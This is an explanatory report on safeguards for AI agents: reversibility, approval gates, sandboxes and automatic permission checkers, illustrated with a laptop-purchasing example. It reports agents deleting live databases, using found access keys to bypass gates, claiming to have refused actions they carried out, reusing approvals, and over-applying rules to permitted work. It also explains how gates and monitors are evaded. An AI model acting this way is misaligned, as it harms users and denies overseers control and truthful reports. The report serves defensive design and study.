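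Slowing down irreversible actions can do more harm than good if it blocks too many legitimate ones. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that blocks an action unless it can find a sufficiently reliable way to undo it. The gate rates a sequence of steps by the step that is hardest to undo, so one irreversible step is enough to block the whole sequence. They tested six models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The gate improved task scores in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but five did worse on the shop tasks, where the gate often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted.

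Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for an undo path. For the one model Kang and colleagues examined more closely, a version that came close to blocking every change did about as well. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the gate prevented. Still, the shop results are a good reason to hold an irreversible action for a decision instead of refusing it, since many irreversible actions are what the customer asked for.

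### Devices for slowing and undoing

A firm can make harmful actions less likely to go through or easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues stress that how easily an action can be undone depends on the tools. No model, however capable, can recall a settled payment, but a payment service with a cancellation function can give the model a few hours to try to cancel a payment.

A system can sort actions into **tiers** and treat each tier differently. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which agents work alongside a person, the developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. An agent needs the user's approval to upload a file but can scroll a page at once. For a "maybe" action, such as clicking a button, a model decides whether to ask the user. Claude Code's auto mode also has a model make this decision.

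Sorting actions into tiers is difficult. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tool ratings with an AI system's help, he agreed with the draft class for only 75 and chose a higher one for 67. Tiers also don't necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs, mostly customer-service work, and found that their system would have stopped for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times under the simple rule of stopping every change.

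A waiting period delays a requested action so that someone can cancel it. For example, a change to a supplier's bank details might take effect after 24 hours, with an immediate message to the owner. The delay only helps if someone reads the message in time to cancel.

The buyer agent can write emails to ten suppliers, save them as drafts in a folder, and correct them as often as needed. Sending them is the only irreversible step, so it is the only one that needs a check.

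Soft deletion hides a record for a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, before permanently deleting it. The deletion can be reversed during that period, as long as the agent cannot shorten the period or permanently delete the hidden record itself.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, and a rollback returns the system to that copy. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions with effects outside the system. Snapshots are fast enough for this, and the delay is small compared with a $50,000 mistake. The existing tools that *DeltaBox* (2026) compares take between about ten milliseconds and two seconds. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports a 14.5% slowdown, or about 1.8 seconds per operation.

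A snapshot can restore only the system it copies. If an agent rents a server from a cloud provider, restoring the firm's own files does not end the rental. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* concludes that the sandbox would need an inverse for every outside request it permits, such as a command that shuts the server down. Undoing one action with another in this way is compensation in the sense of *Sagas*.

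### How well undo works

Returning a system to its earlier state can destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then undid the agent's change in different ways. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the merging software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

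The same thing happened in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added to it later. The database then looked as it had at the start, so a test comparing only the beginning and end would have shown a perfect recovery. These were small trials with invented files, but the same problem can happen when someone restores an old version of a shared document.

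Partial rollbacks cause new problems. *DeltaBox* describes agent systems that restore files but not the programs running at the time, so the two no longer match. Full snapshots avoid this, but they don't always help the agent do its job. In *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026), coding agents could go back to earlier snapshots of the whole machine instead of starting again. How much this helped depended mainly on whether the agents had made progress outside the code, for example in databases and running services.

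An agent's own record of the task has to match the restored system too. If the firm cancels the laptop order but leaves the buyer's history unchanged, the buyer may continue as though the laptops were coming. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its environment and keeps a memory of the earlier attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback if it gives a concrete reason, and it keeps a lesson from the failure afterwards. Letting the agent make the request works for honest errors, but an agent that is following planted instructions has no reason to ask, so somebody else must be able to order a rollback.

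Reports from real use are less encouraging than results from the research systems. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched public records on 50 agent systems and found 128 reports of people using a recovery mechanism on real work. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in ten. Of the 15 reports involving undo or rollback, one ended in full recovery. One user undid an agent's bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes too. Another found that the undo command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents, which is a particular worry for agent teams.

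Most of this evidence comes from bug reports, and people seldom report an undo that worked, so these figures should not be read as failure rates. That objection applies less to Hapuarachchi's finding that none of the 38 systems outside research offered a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems. Research offers little more. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

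### Whether agents pause without being made to

Friction would matter less if agents reliably stopped before irreversible steps. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one task the model should complete and a nearly identical one with a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. A pair counted only if the model handled both tasks correctly. On the pairs about high-stakes actions, scores ranged from 6.7% to 53.3%.

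The models were no more careful when a task involved changing records. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for a report. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Sometimes an agent carried out an action and then told the user it had declined.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found somewhat more sensitivity to reversibility. It repeated tests on 13 agents, replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one. In one version of the test, four of the agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. Going ahead more often is sensible only if someone hears about the action in time to reverse it. In another version, 12 agents took the action, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs in which they took it.

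Khurdi ran the same tasks many times, including one where the agent should have stopped because a change needed an advisory board's approval. Claude Opus 4.6 made unauthorised changes in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B went ahead in 12 of 16 runs while reporting that it had refused, so anyone who read its messages without checking the database would have passed it. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage, and some of the damage was mild. In three of the other models, 18 of the 20 damaging runs edited notes and descriptions but not the status of the change.

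Developers have released newer models since these tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, even though Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that it recognises them as transgressions.

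An agent can also become less cautious over time. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file on a personal test machine and says there is no need to confirm. The agent then turns this remark about one small task into a general policy, saving a note that the user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". The owner should therefore keep the tiers in the harness, where the agent's notes cannot change them.

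In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents that were falsely accused of mistakes often undid correct work. The rate of needless corrections fell from 41.9% to 11.9% when the harness held back destructive steps until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. A written rule demanding similar evidence, used instead of the check, lowered the rate to 13.2%. But these agents were trying too hard to please the user, and there is less reason to trust a written rule when an agent is following instructions planted by someone else.

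### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, said that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. When he asked the agent whether a rollback could recover the data, it said no. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The ban on changes existed only as an instruction to the agent, and a harness that enforced it would have prevented the deletion. Users also need to be able to see the available snapshots for themselves, because the agent's wrong answer nearly kept Lemkin from trying the rollback.

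The following April, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. According to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, he blamed the coding tool Cursor and the Claude Opus model, among others. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a post on a programmers' community site, adds that the agent used an access key it had found in the code and deleted the backups too. Nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds. Soft deletion by the database host, or a backup that the key could not reach, would have left time to recover the data.

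*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. Asking the agent to confirm that it was working on the test copy would have helped little, because it had already mistaken the live database for that copy. The harness could have looked up the database's real name and shown it to an approver. A snapshot taken just before the deletion and stored elsewhere would have kept the data that the older backups lacked.

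## Approval gates: separating the proposal of an action from its execution

In all three of those cases, the agent that decided on the deletion could also carry it out. An approval gate removes the agent's ability to execute its own decision, but a separate approver and executor are not enough. The gate's effectiveness also depends heavily on exactly what the approval covers, how long it lasts and whether the agent has another way to act.

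### How a request passes through a gate

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested a gate for agents that run commands on a computer. It consists of 1,635 lines of Python and a policy file of 17 rules, stored where the agent cannot change them. In a similar system, the laptop order would go through these steps:

1. The buyer submits a typed request, a form that names one operation from a fixed list and gives the supplier, quantity and price in separate fields.
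2. A policy returns allow, ask or deny. For $48,000 it returns ask.
3. The approver permits the order, and the gate records an approval for that order alone.
4. The executor checks the approval again, uses it up and places the order.
5. The log records every step, and an auditor reviews it on a schedule.

If the approver does not answer, or part of the system breaks, the order does not go ahead.

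The form matters because an agent can write the same command in many ways in free text, and a rule that looks for one wording will miss the others. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that a rule matching the text of a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about any command that it cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. With a form, the policy only has to compare the number in the price field with a limit.

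Policies often contain overlapping rules, so the sequence in which the software checks them can change the result. Claude Code looks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and the first match decides. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask. Suppose the firm allows all orders from its regular supplier but wants to be asked about orders above $10,000. If the laptops come from the regular supplier, Claude Code's sequence would hold the request for approval. Docker's would let it through because the allow rule matches first.

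The approval policy should use fixed logic rather than a model's opinion to decide how risky an operation is, as AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises its customers. A language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent could be steered into rating a dangerous request as low-risk.

When the policy returns "ask", the approver needs to see the request itself, not the agent's account of it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) asked 15 language models to approve sending an email with an extra recipient the user had never mentioned. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the recipient. All 15 refused when they saw a summary that trusted software had generated from the request. Over a wider set of attacks, the trusted summary raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16%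 of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

The approval then has to apply to one exact action. European payment rules already require that the code a customer enters to confirm an online payment be valid for only one specific amount and payee. For an agent, the software can compute a hash of the request, a short code that changes if any part of the request changes, and store it with the approval. If the buyer later changes the order from 40 laptops to 60, the hashes no longer match and the executor rejects the request. But Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and could measure this property in eight, of which four can run a different action from the one approved.

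An approval should also expire and work only once. Otherwise, the buyer could reuse last month's approval to order another 40 laptops. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such permissions, an approval is used up as soon as the executor starts the action, even if the action then fails. A payment that times out would therefore need fresh approval before a retry. This is inconvenient, but the first payment may have gone through despite the error.

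### Why the executor checks again

Hours may pass between the approval and the order, and the owner may change their mind. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security flaws, since fixed, from three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action that ran. In the other five, the approval stayed valid even though the facts behind it had changed, for example because somebody had rewritten the approved script.

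The executor should therefore confirm, when it acts, that the approval is still in force and that the facts it was based on still hold. It has to make both checks on the same approval. Suppose the owner approves the laptops at the supplier's first quote. The supplier revises the quote, and the owner approves the new one, then withdraws that approval but forgets to withdraw the first. An executor that checks separately for an approval in force and a current quote will find the first approval and the revised quote, and will place the order at the new price even though the owner has withdrawn approval for it.

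Agents do not reliably check whether they still have permission to act. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which they could lose permission partway through, and stated the permission rule in the prompt. When nobody told them that permission had changed, all five usually finished the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all the unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma.

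In a related test, coding agents tried to publish changes after the approval had been withdrawn. A publishing service that checked only whether the files were unchanged let all 12 changes through, while one that also checked the approval blocked them all. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agents continued after the refusal by publishing to a test site that they had separate permission to use, as their instructions suggested. The extra check took less than a millisecond on average, out of about 50 milliseconds for the whole operation.

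### Records, silence and faults

A log is only useful if it is complete, and it can lose records when several agents write to it at once. In Jing's system, 9.7% of records disappeared without warning when two programs wrote to the log together, and 31.3% disappeared with eight. Making the programs take turns ended the losses, although each write then took about 4.5 times as long. The problem matters more for a team of agents than for a single agent, because the buyer, approver and executor may all write to the log at the same moment.

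Jing's gate treats an approval request as denied if it goes unanswered for a fixed time, and does not attribute the denial to anyone. This prevents the buyer from getting its laptops by waiting for the owner to go on holiday. However, urgent and sensible orders will also fail while the owner is away.

A gate should also "fail closed", meaning that it refuses the request if something breaks, such as when the policy file is missing or the log cannot accept a record. Jing tested a system designed to do this by deliberately breaking it in 32 ways, for example by corrupting the policy, and it failed closed 87.5% of the time.

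An agent may respond to a refusal by asking again. Kodathala and colleagues recommend limiting the number of requests, merging duplicates and locking out an agent after repeated denials. They could measure this in seven systems, none of which limited repeated requests within a run.

### How many attacks Jing's gate stopped

Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases. Of these, 54 were ordinary tasks, 74 were openly dangerous operations, and 122 were dangerous operations worded to slip past the rules. Another 31 tested what happened when a request or file changed after approval, or when an agent forged or reused an approval. The remaining 32 were the deliberate faults. The main results come from the 117 disguised operations that could actually run. These four versions show the progression:

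| Version | Attacks permitted, of 117 | Ordinary tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Simple gate that checks the command's text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full architecture | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full architecture with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The simple gate stopped 64 attacks, the rest of the architecture stopped 15 more, and the sandbox stopped another 27. Jing measured the sandbox's effect by comparing two versions that differed only in the sandbox, so the division of roles did not cause that last improvement. A single agent with no approver could get it too.

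The sandbox catches attacks that the gate misses because it works at a different point. According to a University of Vermont guide to Claude Code, permission rules run inside the program before a tool starts, and the operating system then enforces the sandbox on whatever the command does. The gate has to predict from a description whether a command will touch a protected folder, whereas the operating system can block the attempt to write to that folder, however the command is worded.

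Another reason not to credit the second decision-maker with these results is that Jing counted every "ask" as approved, on the pessimistic assumption that an agent might grant its own request. The only attacks counted as stopped were therefore those that the gate's fixed rules refused outright. An approver might have stopped some of the others if attentive, or none if careless, but the experiment did not measure this. It is good evidence for enforcing rules outside the model, but much weaker evidence that a separate approver helps.

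The 7.7% also needs some care because it comes from a software model that Jing used to predict how the sandbox would behave across the full set of cases. Jing also ran 94 of the attack commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that tested it properly, five (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, since none of the five attacks that the model predicted would succeed did so. In one of the successful attacks, the agent deleted a file outside the permitted area, because the real sandbox restricted deleting less widely than writing. Still, the real sandbox made a difference. When Jing ran 88 of the commands with and without it, 45 were refused with it but executed without it, and none showed the reverse.

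The sandbox also caused all six refusals of ordinary tasks. The gate permitted work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox did not let programs write there. The gate refused none of the 54 tasks, so matching the two lists of permitted folders should prevent most of these refusals.

### Four defects that design review missed

Jing's tests uncovered four mistakes in the software. None had come up when Jing reviewed the design.

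The first was a programming error that made two kinds of request fail every time. The gate treated each failure as a denial, so it seemed stricter than before although part of it had stopped working. This error would have raised the gate's score on a test that used only attacks, so a test also needs legitimate requests to reveal it.

The second was the loss of log records described above, which appears only when several programs write at once.

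The third was that the gate took a fingerprint of the request but not of the file it referred to. Somebody could get approval for a harmless file, change its contents and have the executor run the new version. In two of seven trials, this deleted a decoy file that Jing had planted. After the repair, none of the seven ran. In the wider set of 31 cases involving changed requests, changed files and misused approvals, having the executor recheck the file raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The same check stopped none of the 117 disguised attacks, so the headline figures don't reflect its benefit.

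The fourth defect was that an agent could use an approval more than once. The logs looked normal when this happened, and Jing noticed the problem only after trying to reuse an old approval. The blocking rate in the relevant tests rose from 77.8% to 100% once approvals became single-use.

Most of these are the properties that define a gate, so even a good written description of a gate is weak evidence that it works. The owner of the laptop firm could easily test one by submitting a harmless order, changing the quantity after approval, and trying to place the same order twice.

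### Telling the model to ask first

Telling an agent to seek approval before doing anything dangerous is much simpler than building an approval gate, but it proved unreliable in Jing's tests of Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Jing told each model to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had it judge 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. All five judgements agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

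The 78.1% figure probably makes the models look worse than they were. Jing again counted a request for approval as permission, although the instruction told the models to ask for approval. By this measure GPT-6 Astra permitted 100% of the dangerous operations, because it never refused outright. But across all its answers, it asked for confirmation about a third of the time, and if a person had been there to answer, some of those operations would not have gone ahead. The models were also judging isolated commands, not working through a task. The test does support the conclusion that an instruction cannot hold an action back by itself. If the model asks for approval and nobody is there to answer, something other than the model has to keep the action from running.

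Compared on the same basis, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks, and the full system with its sandbox permitted 9 of 117. Opus 5 held up one of 30 ordinary tasks, and the system held up six of 54. The two sets of cases were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the difference on attacks is very large. The fixed rules cost nothing in model usage, while the three models cost an average of $0.22 per judgement.

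### When agents rarely try

Results differ for agents doing ordinary programming work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a one-page file of rules restrains coding agents. Four agents wrote code with the file, without it, or with a neutral file of similar length. Three of them, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, also did tasks that tempted them to break a rule. In some tasks, a service refused their request while the documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". In others, they could take a destructive shortcut, follow an instruction planted in a file or install an invented software package. Dhuri switched off the products' own permission prompts and placed a gate in front of an imitation of the service.

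In 90 runs behind the gate, agents attempted forbidden requests in only five, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In 45 comparable runs with the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the imitation service in seven, and the service itself rejected them in three of those.

Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the rules file, both behind the gate and without it. A script error put all of those runs behind the gate, so the experiment cannot show how often the rules file alone would have prevented a crossing. OpenCode's results suggest that the file had some influence, though five runs with it and five without are too few to settle the question. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access key it had found in the project. In the five runs with the file, the key never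 reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt.

The file also made Codex perform worse on hidden tests. It included a rule to prevent duplicate payments, and Codex applied this rule in parts of the program where the task had not asked for it. Codex's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The effect of an instruction depends on how each agent interprets it, which is a problem when the instruction is meant to protect money.

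Rare events also make it hard to measure whether a control works. Each group had 15 runs for each type of temptation, and finding no crossings in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 280 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a rules file had reduced crossings from 5% to 1%.

A low base rate of harmful requests also reduces the measured value of the gate. In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, the benefit is q·d·L, where q is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of those that the check catches, and L is the loss from each. Jing's attack figures concern d, because every attack case is harmful by design. Dhuri's experiment gives a rough idea of q for agents that face a temptation but mostly behave well. For everyday requests, q is probably lower.

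Jing's full system with the sandbox stopped 92% of the attacks and refused 11.1% of ordinary tasks. At those rates, if one in 20 of 1,000 requests is harmful, the system stops 46 of the 50 harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 105 good ones. If one in 500 is harmful, it stops about two and wrongly refuses about 111. Even if each check were free, the system would then be worthwhile only if a harmful action did about 60 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That is easily true of deleting a customer database and probably false of misfiling a document. When harmful requests are rare, fixing the mismatch that caused the refusals would also do more good than catching the last 8% of attacks.

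A gate that has blocked nothing may still be worth keeping. Claude Code and Codex made no forbidden requests in 60 runs behind Dhuri's gate, so it had no measured benefit for those two agents. But that result would be unsurprising even if they made a forbidden request in one run in 30. The firm also cannot assume the rate will stay low, because an outsider can plant instructions at any time.

### Harmful actions that the policy permits

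A gate only applies its policy, and the policy may be wrong or incomplete. The $40 keyboard goes straight through, and so might 1,200 keyboards ordered separately, which cost the same $48,000 as the laptops. Kodathala and colleagues found that their approval system could not stop actions that the policy allowed. A running total catches repeated small orders, but only if somebody included one in the policy.

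The executor's second check has the same weakness. It can confirm that the approval is current and covers exactly 40 laptops, but not that the firm needs 40. Santos-Grueiro therefore excludes from the check's guarantee any facts that the policy omits. Kodathala and colleagues exclude cases where a person approves a harmful action after seeing an accurate summary of it. How often that happens depends on how good the approver is.

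### Collusion, and access rules that follow a request between agents

If the buyer and the approver collude, every part of the gate may still operate correctly: the request is well-formed, the approval is genuine, and the executor finds that everything matches. Jing excluded collusion from the experiment, so the 7.7% figure does not account for it. This omission matters because the experiments on price-setting sellers showed that agents with compatible aims can coordinate even without a private channel.

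Mandatory access control addresses part of the problem. An administrator sets rules about who may reach what, and the users and programs subject to those rules cannot relax them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to agent teams in a system called SEAGENT. It relies on labels because the ideal rule would block everything beyond the minimum that the user's request requires, and nobody usually knows that minimum in advance. An administrator labels every agent, tool and database, for example as holding private data or as able to send messages outside the company. SEAGENT keeps a map of how information and instructions move between them and applies its rules to whole paths through that map. Depending on the path, it blocks the action, asks the user or lets it proceed.

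In the laptop firm, one agent might be allowed to read the payroll and another to email suppliers. A gate that checks each request separately could permit both. A rule about the path between them can block the email if its contents came from the payroll, even if a third agent passed them on. The same map helps with the confused deputy problem, because the software can trace an instruction to the executor back to an agent that had no authority to give it.

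Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAGENT in their tests, including attacks through untrusted agents and confused deputies. SEAGENT completed about as many tasks as an unprotected system and raised few false alarms in most settings. But they assume that tools come from a trusted source and that agents exceed their authority only when an adversary prompts them to. The results therefore cover prompt injection and related attacks, but not an agent that overreaches on its own initiative or two agents that pursue a shared aim through steps the rules allow.

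### Actions that never reach the gate

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, that a system must check every access, is hard to satisfy with agents because they often have several ways to do the same thing. In Anthropic's example, a user restricts Claude Code's web tool to approved sites but still lets the agent run commands, some of which can reach any site. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification tries to close such gaps by defining eight points at which a policy can apply, starting before the agent begins work. A policy can also return a fourth verdict, "warn".

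Dhuri's gate used a fixed list of forbidden requests, which was possible because Dhuri had designed every temptation in advance. The gate did not cover the tests with the invented software package, because installing a package did not involve the service behind it. Codex added the package in one of those runs, with the neutral file.

Jing ran into the same problem while measuring the sandbox. With the protection switched off for comparison, two test commands reached outside Jing's test copy and deleted a protected file in the live installation. An automatic check detected the change, and Jing restored the file and repeated the test without those commands.

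Agents probably bypass approval gates most often by using stray passwords and access keys. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database used a key it had found in the code, and OpenCode used found keys in nine of Dhuri's runs. If the laptop firm keeps a spare card number in a shared folder, the buyer can pay the supplier directly without the approver ever receiving a request.

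## Who should approve: a person, a model or a fixed rule

The laptop firm's safety still depends on who or what approves or rejects requests, even if the firm finds every stray card number and every request reaches the approval gate.

### What each approver is good at

A person knows what the purchase is for. The owner may know that a department is closing next month and needs no new machines, even though nobody has written this down where an agent could read it. The owner also bears the loss from a bad purchase, and staff, customers and courts can hold the owner responsible for it.

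A model approver does not get tired, and it can compare what someone asked for with what the agent is about to do. Anthropic gives an example from its own use of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model checks the agent's actions. Someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The model blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. A rule banning that role would also have stopped the agent, but it would have blocked people who needed the role. But a model approver may miss the same problems the agent misses.

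A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and no argument or planted text can change that answer. Its value depends on how exact it is. In *AJAR*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested various defences against actions that a task did not need. They measured the weighted share of these actions that each defence would have allowed, counting an irreversible action affecting money or other people 27 times as heavily as a harmless read. A rule that listed only the permitted tools allowed 36%, because a payment tool can be used to pay anyone. A rule that also fixed the details, such as the payee and the amount, allowed 0.2%.

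But Sharma and colleagues wrote the exact rule from the benchmark's own answers, and an owner seldom knows every payee and amount in advance. Auto mode, which doesn't need a list of payees and amounts, allowed 30% of a somewhat smaller set of actions. With auto mode, the agent completed 89.0% of ordinary tasks, slightly down from 92.4%.

### How the automatic approvers work

Anthropic describes three routes through auto mode:

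1. Actions that only read, or that match a narrow rule set by the user, go ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. A model checks everything else, including commands, web requests and the creation of subagents.

The model first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, it reasons at greater length and decides again.

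The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also does not see tool outputs, which could contain planted text. But this also hides facts the checker needs. If a user asks the agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picks job 4812, the checker cannot see the list that shows who owns that job.

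Auto-review, the equivalent in OpenAI's Codex, has a reviewer that reads shortened tool outputs and can look things up without changing anything (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The reviewer rates separately how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is.

In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default mode on every plan, which means many users rely on it without having chosen it.

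### People who approve one action after another

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

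Fatigue explains only part of this, since even fresh testers let through about five commands in six. Adding a human reviewer after the automatic check would also have helped little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command damaged the test environment. Developers guarding their own files might check commands more closely. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The planted command was also obviously dangerous, so the study does not show how well people or auto mode judge less obvious cases.

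In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The difference suggests that people engage more with a question about a whole piece of work than with one about a single command. However, a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and some of the rejections must be about taste rather than danger. The 97% approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

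Frequent prompts probably also lead people to weaken their fixed rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed every command, and many others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode ignores such broad rules.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also apply only to flagged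 sessions, and harm is presumably much rarer in ordinary sessions.

Anthropic sells the product it tested, although outside firms ran some of the tests. One of them, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wrote that he would love to believe this but wanted more independent confirmation. The result is also weak evidence for the checker, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off. The Codex figures are better evidence about the value of a reviewer, because auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

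People can also approve overreach even when the prompts are few and in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned work, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven to the participants, who blocked only 53.9%.

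The model had therefore held back every case of overreach, but people then approved nearly half of them. Some people may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake, and no real money was at risk in the simulation. Even so, an owner should not count escalated requests as blocked.

### Why auto mode missed 81% of actions in another test

An earlier version of auto mode did far worse in a stress test reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. Many are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers, and some jobs with similar names belong to other people. An answer key lists exactly what the agent may touch.

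The agent attempted 142 actions outside that scope, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81%. It also blocked 20% of the authorised actions. Auto mode allowed some of the out-of-scope actions because it does not check edits inside the project folder. In this test, some of those files recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, so editing them had the same effect as running a command. The agent often edited a file because it could not find the expected command, not to evade the checker. The checker also missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it did examine.

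These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's study because recognising danger is different from knowing what somebody authorised. The planted commands would be dangerous in almost any project, so the checker only had to understand what they did. Cancelling a computing job, however, is routine, and wrong only if the job belongs to somebody else or the user did not mean that one. Similarly, a model can refuse to send the laptop firm's whole balance to an unknown account without knowing anything about the firm. But an order for 40 laptops at a fair price may be wrong only because the owner did not intend contractors to get one, which the order does not show.

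Anthropic found the same weakness in its own test. In most of the misses it examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

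*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) offers a workable test of what counts as permission. Under its test, "go ahead" authorises what the agent has just proposed, from that point on. A question, even an enthusiastic one, does not authorise it, and neither does silence or an earlier approval for different work. If the owner looks at the buyer's shortlist and asks "could we have these by Friday?", the buyer still has no permission to order.

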